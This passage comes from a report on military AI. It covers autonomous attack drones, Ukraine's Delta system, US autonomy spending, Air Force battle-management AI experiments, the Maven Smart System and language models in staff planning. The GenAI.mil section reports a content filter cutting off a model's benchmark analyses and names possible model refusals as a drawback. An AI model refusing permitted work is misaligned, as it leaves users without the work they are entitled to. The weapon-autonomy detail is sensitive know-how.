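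The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. They have flown in groups of six or seven, and CSIS suggests, but can't confirm, that their cameras may recognize markings on each other's wings. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. The first known drones without modems appeared months later, so an operator may have been involved. Outsiders can easily mistake human piloting for automatic guidance. Lancets' reported hits on fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones seemed to suggest automatic guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike thought a person had steered the final approach.

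CSIS has described the V2U in different ways. Its report on Russia says the country has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system". *Defining Autonomy*, also from CSIS, says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on the platform itself, and that Russia has come closest. The same paper later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are compatible if they refer to different abilities. A drone with end-to-end autonomy would receive a goal, plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike it. The public evidence suggests that the V2U is simpler and flies a prepared mission while running recognition software. If it selects its own targets, it would be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even if it can't plan. In June 2025, before the modem-free drones appeared, the Institute for the Study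 of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that AI-equipped drones still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets.

The V2U performs barely more kinds of task than a drone with terminal guidance. Its crew sets the mission, and it can strike once. The main difference is that it runs without approval for most of a flight rather than for seconds. Russia seems to have removed human approval without making the software general, so a limit on general agents would not restrain one of the most worrying drones of the war. CSIS says Russia has kept deploying and revising the V2U despite civilian casualties, which is evidence against the idea that armies choose narrow systems because they insist on predictability.

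### Delta and the software above the drones

A single FPV strike can take three to six people. Besides the pilot, there may be someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer preparing the explosive, and a commander deciding whether to attack. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. Crews need to avoid wasting drones on a vehicle that another unit has already hit, and to keep their drones clear of each other and of Ukrainian jammers, which often interfere with them. Better guidance on each drone doesn't solve these problems.

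Ukraine manages them with an orchestration layer called Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas region. Delta now takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and electronic warfare units, along with allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots. It also receives output from Griselda, a program that transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and extracts useful details from military group chats. Griselda's founder told CSIS that the program reduces the human labor involved by an estimated 99 percent.

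Delta consists of separate modules. According to Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command*, one shows friendly and enemy forces on a map, and another, Vezha, analyzes battlefield video from drones. In the Target Hub, users create targets and assign units to attack them. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* describes a newer module, Mission Control, that lets a commander divide up areas of responsibility, plan crews' routes and coordinate flights with jamming and air defense. In these descriptions, people make the assignments, and the software records and distributes them.

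Ukraine has ordered its defense forces to use DELTA at every level, according to Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. Janes quoted Denys Shmyhal, then the defense minister, as saying that it would be "the only source for all data exchange". Shmyhal also said an AI component helps to identify Russian equipment. When the Mission Control module opened to all DELTA users, crews were already flying about 900 missions a day through it, according to Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*. Fedorov ordered a wider launch in January 2026, and two months later every corps was using the module. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* reports that data once passed up through a chain of reports now reaches every level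 from battalion to General Staff within minutes. These are the ministry's claims about its own product, but they describe routine use on a larger scale than an experiment could reach.

Simple drones create demand for broader software because they leave many decisions to people. If a drone can only finish an attack, someone has to decide which target it attacks, when, and in what order relative to other drones. More drones require more coordination, and the people doing it have to combine video, intelligence, and information about airspace and supplies.

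Delta meets some of this demand without being a general agent. Its developers added applications one at a time, and each module has a defined job. This makes it about as close as any army has come to Drexler's services model. CSIS expects that orchestration software will eventually make decisions across the whole kill chain, though matching targets to drones would still be a well-defined calculation.

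Planning long-range raids is a much less well-defined task. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone has reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One operator told CSIS that analysts usually write him a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. The plan sets out the flight minute by minute and covers air defenses, satellite images and radar data. Routes for such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. The drone can fly parts of the route by itself, and the operator steers the final approach. Software that follows waypoints can be very narrow, but writing the plan is more like the port planner's work.

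### What the United States is buying

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing uncrewed jets to accompany crewed fighters, separates the layers of autonomy more clearly than any other American program. General Atomics and Anduril built the first two designs. On each, flight-control software keeps the aircraft stable and within its physical limits. Separate mission-autonomy software turns an order, such as to search an area or hold a position beside a fighter, into maneuvers that the flight software carries out. The Air Force owns the standard for the connection between the two, so it can replace the mission software without rewriting the flight software, or move the same mission software to another company's aircraft.

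This separation helps with testing because engineers can approve the flight software once and leave it alone while the mission software changes. The Air Force could also broaden the mission software gradually without redesigning the jet. Shield AI, one of the mission-software suppliers, also uses its Hivemind software for a narrower job on the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone. In a 2024 demonstration in Ukraine, Hivemind worked out the drone's position without GPS. The V-BAT found a Russian air-defense battery and sent the coordinates to a rocket launcher, which struck the battery.

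The Drone Dominance program buys much cheaper machines. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 to acquire about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or around $2,900 each. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that the Army expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

The largest sums are budget requests. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 to develop and field uncrewed systems, had a budget of $225 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, more than its request for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. ExecutiveGov reports $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance in the same year. The two figures probably cover mostly the same money. They differ by $1 billion,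 the same amount the group would get in the regular defense spending bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

A House committee had approved that $1 billion, but the bill was not yet law. Most of the rest depends on a separate $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. In mid-October 2026, MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* reported that Congress had not approved the package. A House budget resolution allowed only $60 billion for defense, largely for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had stalled. Republicans have little time to pass the package without Democratic votes, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January. None of these figures shows how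 much the Pentagon has spent, because even an approved budget only permits spending.

Of the $53.6 billion the Pentagon requested, $16.9 billion was for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, and $4.3 billion for institutions and personnel. Only $4.5 billion, or about 8 percent, was for "collaborative autonomy", the category that sounds closest to software for coordinating many machines. Some of the other categories surely include software, but the request is mainly for equipment.

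Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that if Congress refuses the extra money, the department would buy less and move more slowly, and it might favor cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. Giving up other weapons to keep cheap drones would be better evidence of a preference than asking for extra money, though Michael was also arguing for that money.

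On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command. He gave the job of creating it to Project Agincourt, a one-year effort due to produce an initial capability by October 1, 2027. According to National Law Review, the president can establish the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The project's leaders wrote in the memo Vincent obtained that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Most of the money for buying equipment would stay with the military services.

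The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on each attack or defense than it costs the enemy. The Army's plans under Project Agincourt also list particular machines and jobs: autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance, and equipment for breaching obstacles. In an exchange quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Senator Joni Ernst asked Michael in May whether the Pentagon's rules were keeping pace with the growth of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. He said they needed updating and mentioned underwater mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space. Finding mines and hitting missiles are dangerous tasks that need fast reactions, but neither requires a general agent.

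### Do the purchases show a preference?

The purchases are weak evidence that armies prefer narrow software, because small drones mostly couldn't have run anything broader. A computer able to run a large language model well would probably cost more than a $2,900 drone, let alone a $300 one, and would drain the drone's battery. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because the models have to run on cheap chips and engineers need to retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its decoys or camouflage. CSIS found that immature technology, especially AI, was the main reason fully autonomous weapons were absent from the battlefield in early 2025.

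Jamming weakens radio links, which gives armies a reason to make drones more autonomous. It also prevents drones from relying on a larger model in a distant data center, which keeps their onboard software narrow. The V2U, which is very independent but not at all versatile, fits this pattern.

Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their long-term aim is to maximize autonomy wherever it makes operations more effective, with people limited to decisions about engagement. More autonomy doesn't require more general software. The Fourth Law plans to add automatic bombing, target recognition, navigation without GPS, and takeoff and landing to its guidance module. A drone with all of these could fly a whole mission alone, but it could do little beyond that kind of mission.

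Larger systems have fewer of these constraints, so they are a better test of whether militaries prefer bounded software. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft has room for much more computing than an FPV drone, yet the Air Force still divided its software into layers with separate responsibilities. Ukraine also built Delta as a set of modules, even though it runs on laptops, tablets and phones and doesn't have to fit inside a weapon. These choices suggest that militaries value bounded software even when hardware doesn't require it, because they can test it and replace it piece by piece. However, Delta's basic design is older than today's language models, so it isn't evidence of what Ukraine would choose today.

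According to CSIS, Russian developers adapt openly available language models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use, while Russia's mass-produced attack drones carry simple vision software. This fits the idea that the drones use simple software because hitting a truck is a narrow task, which is a simpler explanation than a preference for predictability or a shortage of chips. Cheaper chips would let an attack drone recognize more targets and fly in worse weather, but it would gain little from being able to write a fuel plan. Officers who decide where to send hundreds of drones and how to keep them supplied have much more use for software that can do both.

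## Single-task AI in the command post: Maven and the Air Force experiments

The US Air Force is testing whether many small programs, each handling one decision, can give officers who direct aircraft and weapons the help they need. This approach is close to Drexler's services model. In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments to test it, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Meanwhile, the Pentagon's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, has expanded from one task to most of the work between spotting a target and striking it.

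### Cutting command into 52 decisions

The experiments are based on the "Transformational Model," which Colonel Jonathan Zall began in 2022. The model divides command and control into 52 decisions and lists what a person needs to know for each, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Thirteen of the decisions belong to battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight. The others fall under battle command, battle planning and battle analysis.

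Each decision feeds the next. Suppose an unknown ship appears off a coast. A battle manager first decides what to do about it, such as attack it, rescue its crew or leave it alone. If the manager decides to attack, he or she then picks a weapon, which is the "match effectors" step in the model. The manager then completes the course of action by adding whatever else the attack needs, such as tanker aircraft, escorts and jamming.

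The Air Force hopes to buy a separate "microservice", a small program with one job, for each decision, so that it can later swap any of them for a better one. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the service's command-and-control programs, gave another reason for keeping the jobs small. When the use is narrow, he said, operators have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like, so they can check the software's work. His argument requires less than the usual case for narrow systems, which relies on testing, because the operator only has to recognize a bad answer.

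### How a weapon-matching service works

Take an invented case. A missile launcher is parked in the open near a village, under thick cloud, and will probably drive off in 30 minutes. The commander wants it destroyed before then without harm to the village, and would like to save the cruise missiles for later. The service reads these facts along with a list of the weapons in reach:

| Weapon | Time to impact | Chance of destroying the launcher | Problem | Output |
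|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided bomb from a fighter | 18 min | 80% | None | Ranked first |
| Cruise missile from a destroyer | 25 min | 85% | The commander wants to save these | Ranked second |
| Infrared-guided missile from a fighter | 10 min | 85% in clear weather | Can't see through the cloud | Rejected |
| Army rockets | 6 min | 70% | Could hit the village | Rejected |
| Heavy bomb from a distant bomber | 45 min | 90% | Arrives too late | Rejected |

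The service rejects every weapon that breaks a fixed constraint and ranks the rest by how well they fit the commander's wishes. It ranks the bomb above the cruise missile even though the bomb is slightly less likely to work.

If nobody tells the service about the cloud, it ranks the infrared missile first because that option is quick, appears likely to succeed, and saves the cruise missiles. The list looks as sensible as before. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, described this mistake to reporters after the second round, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

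Real cases have many more variables. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager who took part, said a task might need one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. Ten candidates for each of the four would make 10,000 combinations, which a computer can go through in a few minutes but a crew cannot.

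A program with a bounded job can still be complex, like Drexler's translation system. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* reports that the Air Force told companies what outputs it expected and left the design to them. A weapon-matching service could be a short piece of ordinary code or a large language model that always gets the same question.

### The three rounds of 2025

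An Air Force release by Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the method. Battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools while software developers watched. The developers then wrote programs to help, which the battle managers used in a similar scenario. Each round lasted two weeks and took place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas.

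The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is the official account of the second round, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the official account of the third. General Claude added some timings for the second round, which appear in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
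|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to do about an object | Which weapon to use | How to build a course of action |
| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military |
| Operators | US, Canada | US | US, Canada, UK |
| People alone | Time not published | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| With AI | Decisions 7 times faster | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
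| Number of options | 3 times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | Not published |
| Share usable, AI | Errors "on par" with people's | About 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |
| Share usable, people | Not published | Not published | 48% |

The speed figures for DASH 2 differ. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain by also counting the extra options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, and one airman said the baseline time was about ten minutes. Ohlund's lower figure may include the time people spent reading the list and choosing from it, which is the time a commander cares about, but the Air Force didn't explain how it measured speed.

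The accounts of quality differ too. According to the official release, the software was about as accurate as people. A few days later Claude said that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and Blumenstein's Air Force article *DAF BATTLE NETWORK 'as lethal as ever,' says C3BM leader* quotes him as saying that some were viable and some were not. Both statements can be true, because people also make unworkable plans. If the 48 percent from the third round is typical, matching human accuracy is a low standard.

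A large number of solutions makes errors harder to manage. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be useless. The Air Force has not published how often the first-ranked option worked, which would be the useful number because a battle manager sees only the top of the list.

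Claude blamed the bad plans on the two-week deadline, which left no time for checks and balances, and said a working system would need longer. Ohlund projected that one change to an algorithm would have raised a company's validity from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some answers were wrong because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data.

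DASH 3 only partly fixed this. The simulation couldn't model weather properly, so people announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of the round, while Ohlund said in the official release that it wasn't a primary one. Either way, the round that produced the 97 percent figure did not fully test the weakness the previous round had exposed.

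That figure needs other qualifications, many of which Ohlund himself gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). It is for the best tool, while the 48 percent is for people in general. The winning company had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could process. The people had about 20 pages to read and had to solve problems outside their training, such as protecting a Navy vessel adrift. One of them was an airman with two years' training and no experience in electronic warfare. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

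The releases also omit how many plans the evaluators scored, what made a plan "viable", and whether the evaluators knew which plans came from a machine. The 97 percent could mean 29 plans out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000. In the first round, at least, crews worked without the software first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. Practice can't explain a drop from 16 minutes to eight seconds, so the gain in speed is almost certainly real, but the gain in quality remains uncertain.

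### What people do between the services

In May 2026 the Air Force tried joining three microservices in a larger experiment called MASH, which Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Software from different companies handled the same three decisions in sequence. An Air Force Research Laboratory program, which the laboratory calls an "orchestrator", passed data between the companies' software. It only connects other programs, unlike Delta, which helps Ukrainian commanders assign drones.

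Captain Adam Sochia said that before the software arrived, his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with it they could finish five or six in the same time. This is one officer's estimate, and the Air Force did not say what share of the plans were usable. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

The share of usable plans matters more when services are chained, because a later service can build a good plan around a bad choice of weapon. If each of three services is right 97 percent of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, the chain is right about 91 percent of the time. For all 13 battle-management decisions, the figure falls to 67 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the result, which is too harsh for some errors. Still, it shows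 why a chain of accurate services can be unreliable unless something checks the work along the way.

In these experiments, people check the software's output, supply facts it lacks, and choose from its lists. They also take the result to someone with the authority to act on it. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber attack and can only package the options for a general.

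Checking the software's suggestions is harder than Cropsey implies. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He valued the software because it offered options he would not have considered, but he also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. He is therefore least likely to notice a mistake in the unfamiliar suggestions that help him most.

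Ohlund expects the human role to shrink. He told SIGNAL Media that a person in the loop helps create the options, while a person on the loop lets the computer make, prioritize and sequence all the recommendations and then makes some final decisions. That is more cautious than the usual meaning of "on the loop", but software would do most of the work of connecting one decision to the next.

The experiments are also moving toward problems that are harder to divide into separate tasks. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario in a later sprint. In the same release, Ohlund said the team was turning to ambiguous problems in which operators weigh trade-offs and have no perfect answer. The release gives no performance figures, and results would be difficult to score, since a percentage of valid plans means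 little when experts disagree about which are valid.

By May 2026 the named sprints had covered three of the 52 decisions, all in battle management. In each, the problem was already on the screen and the answer was due within minutes. The results make it plausible that services can handle much of this work, but they provide very little evidence about open-ended work such as mission analysis.

### From image recognition to the Maven Smart System

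Project Maven started as a narrow tool. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to find and track people and objects in surveillance footage, because analysts who watched video for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, grew out of that work. It now puts many kinds of data on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons.

DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of Maven that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave in March 2026. With three mouse clicks, a user turns something on the map into a detection and sends it into a workflow, which in effect nominates it as a target. The system proposes courses of action and helps the user find the best weapon. The user selects one and moves on to carrying out the strike in the same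 program. Maven, one company's product, therefore already combines weapon matching and course-of-action planning, which the Air Force studied in separate sprints.

The Pentagon's spending on Maven has grown as the system has come to do more. A five-year contract from May 2024 was worth up to $480 million and initially covered five of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

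On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. That status gives the system its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) describes the order and some of the system's complicated history. Part of the original project had already become a program of record in 2023, under the agency that analyzes satellite images. Feinberg's order covers the wider software platform and puts the Pentagon's digital and AI office in charge of it. He also promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability.

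American forces have used Maven in this form in war. Bloomberg (2026) reported that they were using it widely in operations against Iran, and that it had integrated Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The number of targets in that war that passed through Maven is unknown, and the Pentagon refused to discuss the system's use, citing operational security. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although viewers of Stanley's demonstration had concluded that it was.

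Maven's growth suggests that armed forces may not be content with narrow tools. The Pentagon had a good one and kept adding to it. Stanley promoted Maven by saying that decision-makers no longer had to look at eight or nine separate systems. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it had spread because people like it and because it had very little structure in its early years. Users seem to want to move between tasks without switching systems, which advocates of general agents also promise.

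However, the Pentagon widened Maven by adding functions. Maven does many kinds of targeting tasks, and its output can lead directly to a strike. But its users set the goals, and in the workflow Stanley demonstrated, a person had to click to move the work from each function to the next. By those measures, Maven is much closer to a large bundle of services than to the port planner.

The Air Force's approach and Maven also differ in who controls the software that connects the services. The government owns the Air Force's orchestrator and can replace one company's service with another's. Maven belongs to Palantir, and the former official warned that making it the platform for all command and control would lock the Pentagon in for a decade. A limit on general agents would be easier to enforce on the Air Force's system, where inspectors could examine the orchestrator and each service, than on Maven,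 a single proprietary product whose functions change with every update.

The former official was also watching for a change in Maven's purpose. The official said that a system that shares information and shows commanders the battlefield is fundamentally different from one that commands forces. As a program of record, Maven could "in theory" start to do targeting itself. Until now, it has generated targets and passed them to people for review.

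## Language models in staff work, intelligence and planning

Maven and the Air Force's microservices are useful once someone has decided what the problem is. A staff that has just received an order must first work out what the problem is, and each later step depends on what it learned in the earlier ones. If armed forces want general-purpose agents for anything, it should be for this kind of staff work.

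### Planning the defense of a port

Suppose a military staff has to keep a port open for ten days while supply ships unload. Its orders forbid placing weapons in the old town. A fisherman says he saw enemy boats drop mines in the eastern channel, but nobody has confirmed it. The staff would work roughly as follows.

1. **Read the order.** A bounded tool can list the tasks and prohibitions that the order states. It will do worse with what the order implies. For example, the port can't stay open without crane operators, so the staff may have to protect the districts where they live.
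2. **Summarize the intelligence.** Bounded tools can translate intercepts, find ships in satellite images and shorten reports. Deciding which reports matter takes knowledge of the mission, since a staff defending an airfield could ignore the fisherman.
3. **Draft courses of action.** One plan uses only the western channel, which is so shallow that large ships must first unload some cargo onto barges. Another sends minesweepers into the eastern channel. Writing these plans takes some knowledge of tides, cargo, law and the enemy, so a bounded tool isn't enough, although a broad system could deliver the plans and stop.
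4. **Play them against an enemy.** Simulation software can calculate the losses from moves that someone specifies. A broader system is more useful for thinking of the moves, such as an attack on the large ships while they wait for barges.
5. **Compare them.** A bounded tool is enough here once the commander has chosen the criteria.
6. **Write the order.** A bounded tool can fill in the standard format and check that times and unit names match. Explaining the plan's purpose to the units that will carry it out requires the reasoning from the earlier steps.
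7. **Revise when the facts change.** On the third day a patrol discovers that the "mines" are lost fishing floats. The staff has to find everything in the plan that depended on them, including the barges, the fuel for the barges and the guns protecting the waiting ships. A tool that only writes orders can't do this.

Doubts can get lost when information passes between separate tools. A summarizing tool might shorten "one unconfirmed report of mines" in a channel to "mines reported". The planning tool would then treat the channel as closed, and the final order would state as fact that it is mined. A system that keeps the original report with the plan can check the plan against it.

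However, separate bounded tools could share a memory through a common record in which every line of the plan points to the report behind it, and an officer could start each step. A single system would also carry its own misreadings from one step to the next. If it accepted the fisherman's account in step two, it probably wouldn't recheck it in step four.

Keeping everything in one place also creates a secrecy problem. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom imagines an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. Even if each dataset is properly protected, the system could combine them to work out which units will soon be in trouble, which no single document reveals. Armies divide up information partly to prevent this, and an AI planner that needs all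 of it conflicts with that practice.

### What trials and tests have found

The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich described in 2024, dealt mainly with the third step. They put military doctrine into the language model's instructions rather than retraining the model. According to the summary in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), a commander could enter a mission as text or an image and get courses of action within seconds. The original results are now mostly of historical interest, because models have changed so much and drafting is only one part of planning.

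A trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College covered the earlier and less clearly defined work of mission analysis. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, compares a traditional staff of 14 students with a team of two students using AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform. One agent specialized in intelligence preparation and another in the final briefing, while two had the broader titles "Overall" and "Combined". The trial comes close to directly testing whether agents can replace most of a staff. But the teams differed in size as well as software, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of having a smaller team. A third team of two students without agents would have helped to separate them.

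The most detailed evidence on mission analysis comes from the benchmark *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026). *MA-Bench* tested 20 language models on ten invented crises involving real countries. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents, totalling roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words, including intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. Some reports were unconfirmed, and some figures contradicted each other. Each model had to write a mission analysis of at most 3,000 words.

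Military planners had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for these analyses. An analysis earns 9 points for each critical requirement it meets, 5 for each important one and 2 for each useful one, and it loses 5 or 9 points for certain mistakes. Its weighted score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the total available. For example, with one requirement of each kind, 16 points would be available, and an analysis that met the critical and important ones but made one 5-point mistake would score (9 + 5 − 5) / 16, or about 0.56.

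The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate fell as the work demanded more judgment:

| What the requirement called for | Share passed |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion drawn from several facts | 49% |
| A judgment that no document states | 33% |

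The models did best at listing constraints, passing 72 percent of the items, but passed only 31 percent on identifying what the commander would still need to know and 38 percent on identifying the decisions ahead. A bounded tool could list constraints, so the models were weakest at the part of planning that gives a staff the most reason to want a general system.

Most failures were omissions. One set of documents named seven partner governments in a table. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners", which sounds reasonable but doesn't give a staff the names it needs to plan. The models also made about four of the listed mistakes per analysis. In the part that sets out the known facts, they made 44 percent of the mistakes they could have made. A typical one was presenting an unconfirmed report as fact, as in the port example.

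These scores don't show that the models are worse than officers, because no officers wrote analyses for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that writing one analysis would take a planning team a week or more. Officers might also miss many of the requirements, since people scored 48 percent in the Air Force's third experiment. The word limit also lowered the models' scores, and GPT-6 Astra's rose by 0.078 without it. A language model graded the analyses, though it agreed with the majority of a four-planner panel on 78 percent of the items that had a majority.

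Each model in the benchmark received all the documents in a single prompt, so a system of agents that checks its own work might do better. More reasoning time didn't reliably help. Newer and larger models usually beat weaker models from the same family, so scores will probably rise. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but ranked only fifth in coverage, which suggests that a staff might want one model to draft and another to check.

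### The seven projects of the January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, reports monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration.

| Project | Stated aim | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems | Weapon autonomy |
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | General tools |
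| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-enabled simulation | Simulations that could serve either |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours | Faster weapons development |
| Project Grant | Replacing "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Unclear, probably analysis and planning |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for three million personnel | General tools |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for building and deploying agents in office work | General tools |

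Only Swarm Forge is mainly about weapon autonomy, and the strategy's description of it doesn't mention drones. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes Swarm Forge as being about autonomous drone swarms. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it more broadly, as a search for new uses of AI in combat.

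The number of projects is a poor guide to the money. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure in fiscal 2027, besides $53.6 billion for drones and related equipment. Some of that computing will run simulations and help design weapons, but large language models also need a lot of it. Measured by spending requests, general tools are a big part of what the Pentagon wants to buy, though not the biggest.

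Even this strategy orders program managers to use modular designs, whose components other companies can replace without the main contractor's help. But it also calls for officials to redesign their work around AI instead of adding AI to existing procedures, and a general system fits that aim better than a set of single-purpose tools.

### GenAI.mil: chat assistants and agents

GenAI.mil is a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT version is for document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials had also planned to add Claude. But Anthropic wanted contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection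 with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August.

The dispute shows a drawback of buying general models: the supplier may have views about their use. The models can also refuse a task. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's analyses of one crisis and four out of five of its analyses of another.

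GenAI.mil had 800,000 users by early January, 1.2 million in April and 1.7 million in September. Claims about how often people use it are less reliable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. In September his deputy, James Mazol, said that about half a million of the 1.7 million people who had ever used GenAI.mil did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's higher figure that same week. Mazol's account is probably the safest because it separates regular users from people who have tried the site.

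Officials have also pushed people to use the tools. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that the workforce was under pressure to use them after losing many experienced people to a resignation program. The January strategy makes future funding depend mainly on measures of use and "mission impact", which gives managers a reason to raise those measures. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) also quotes Glassman as saying that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for efficiency gains.

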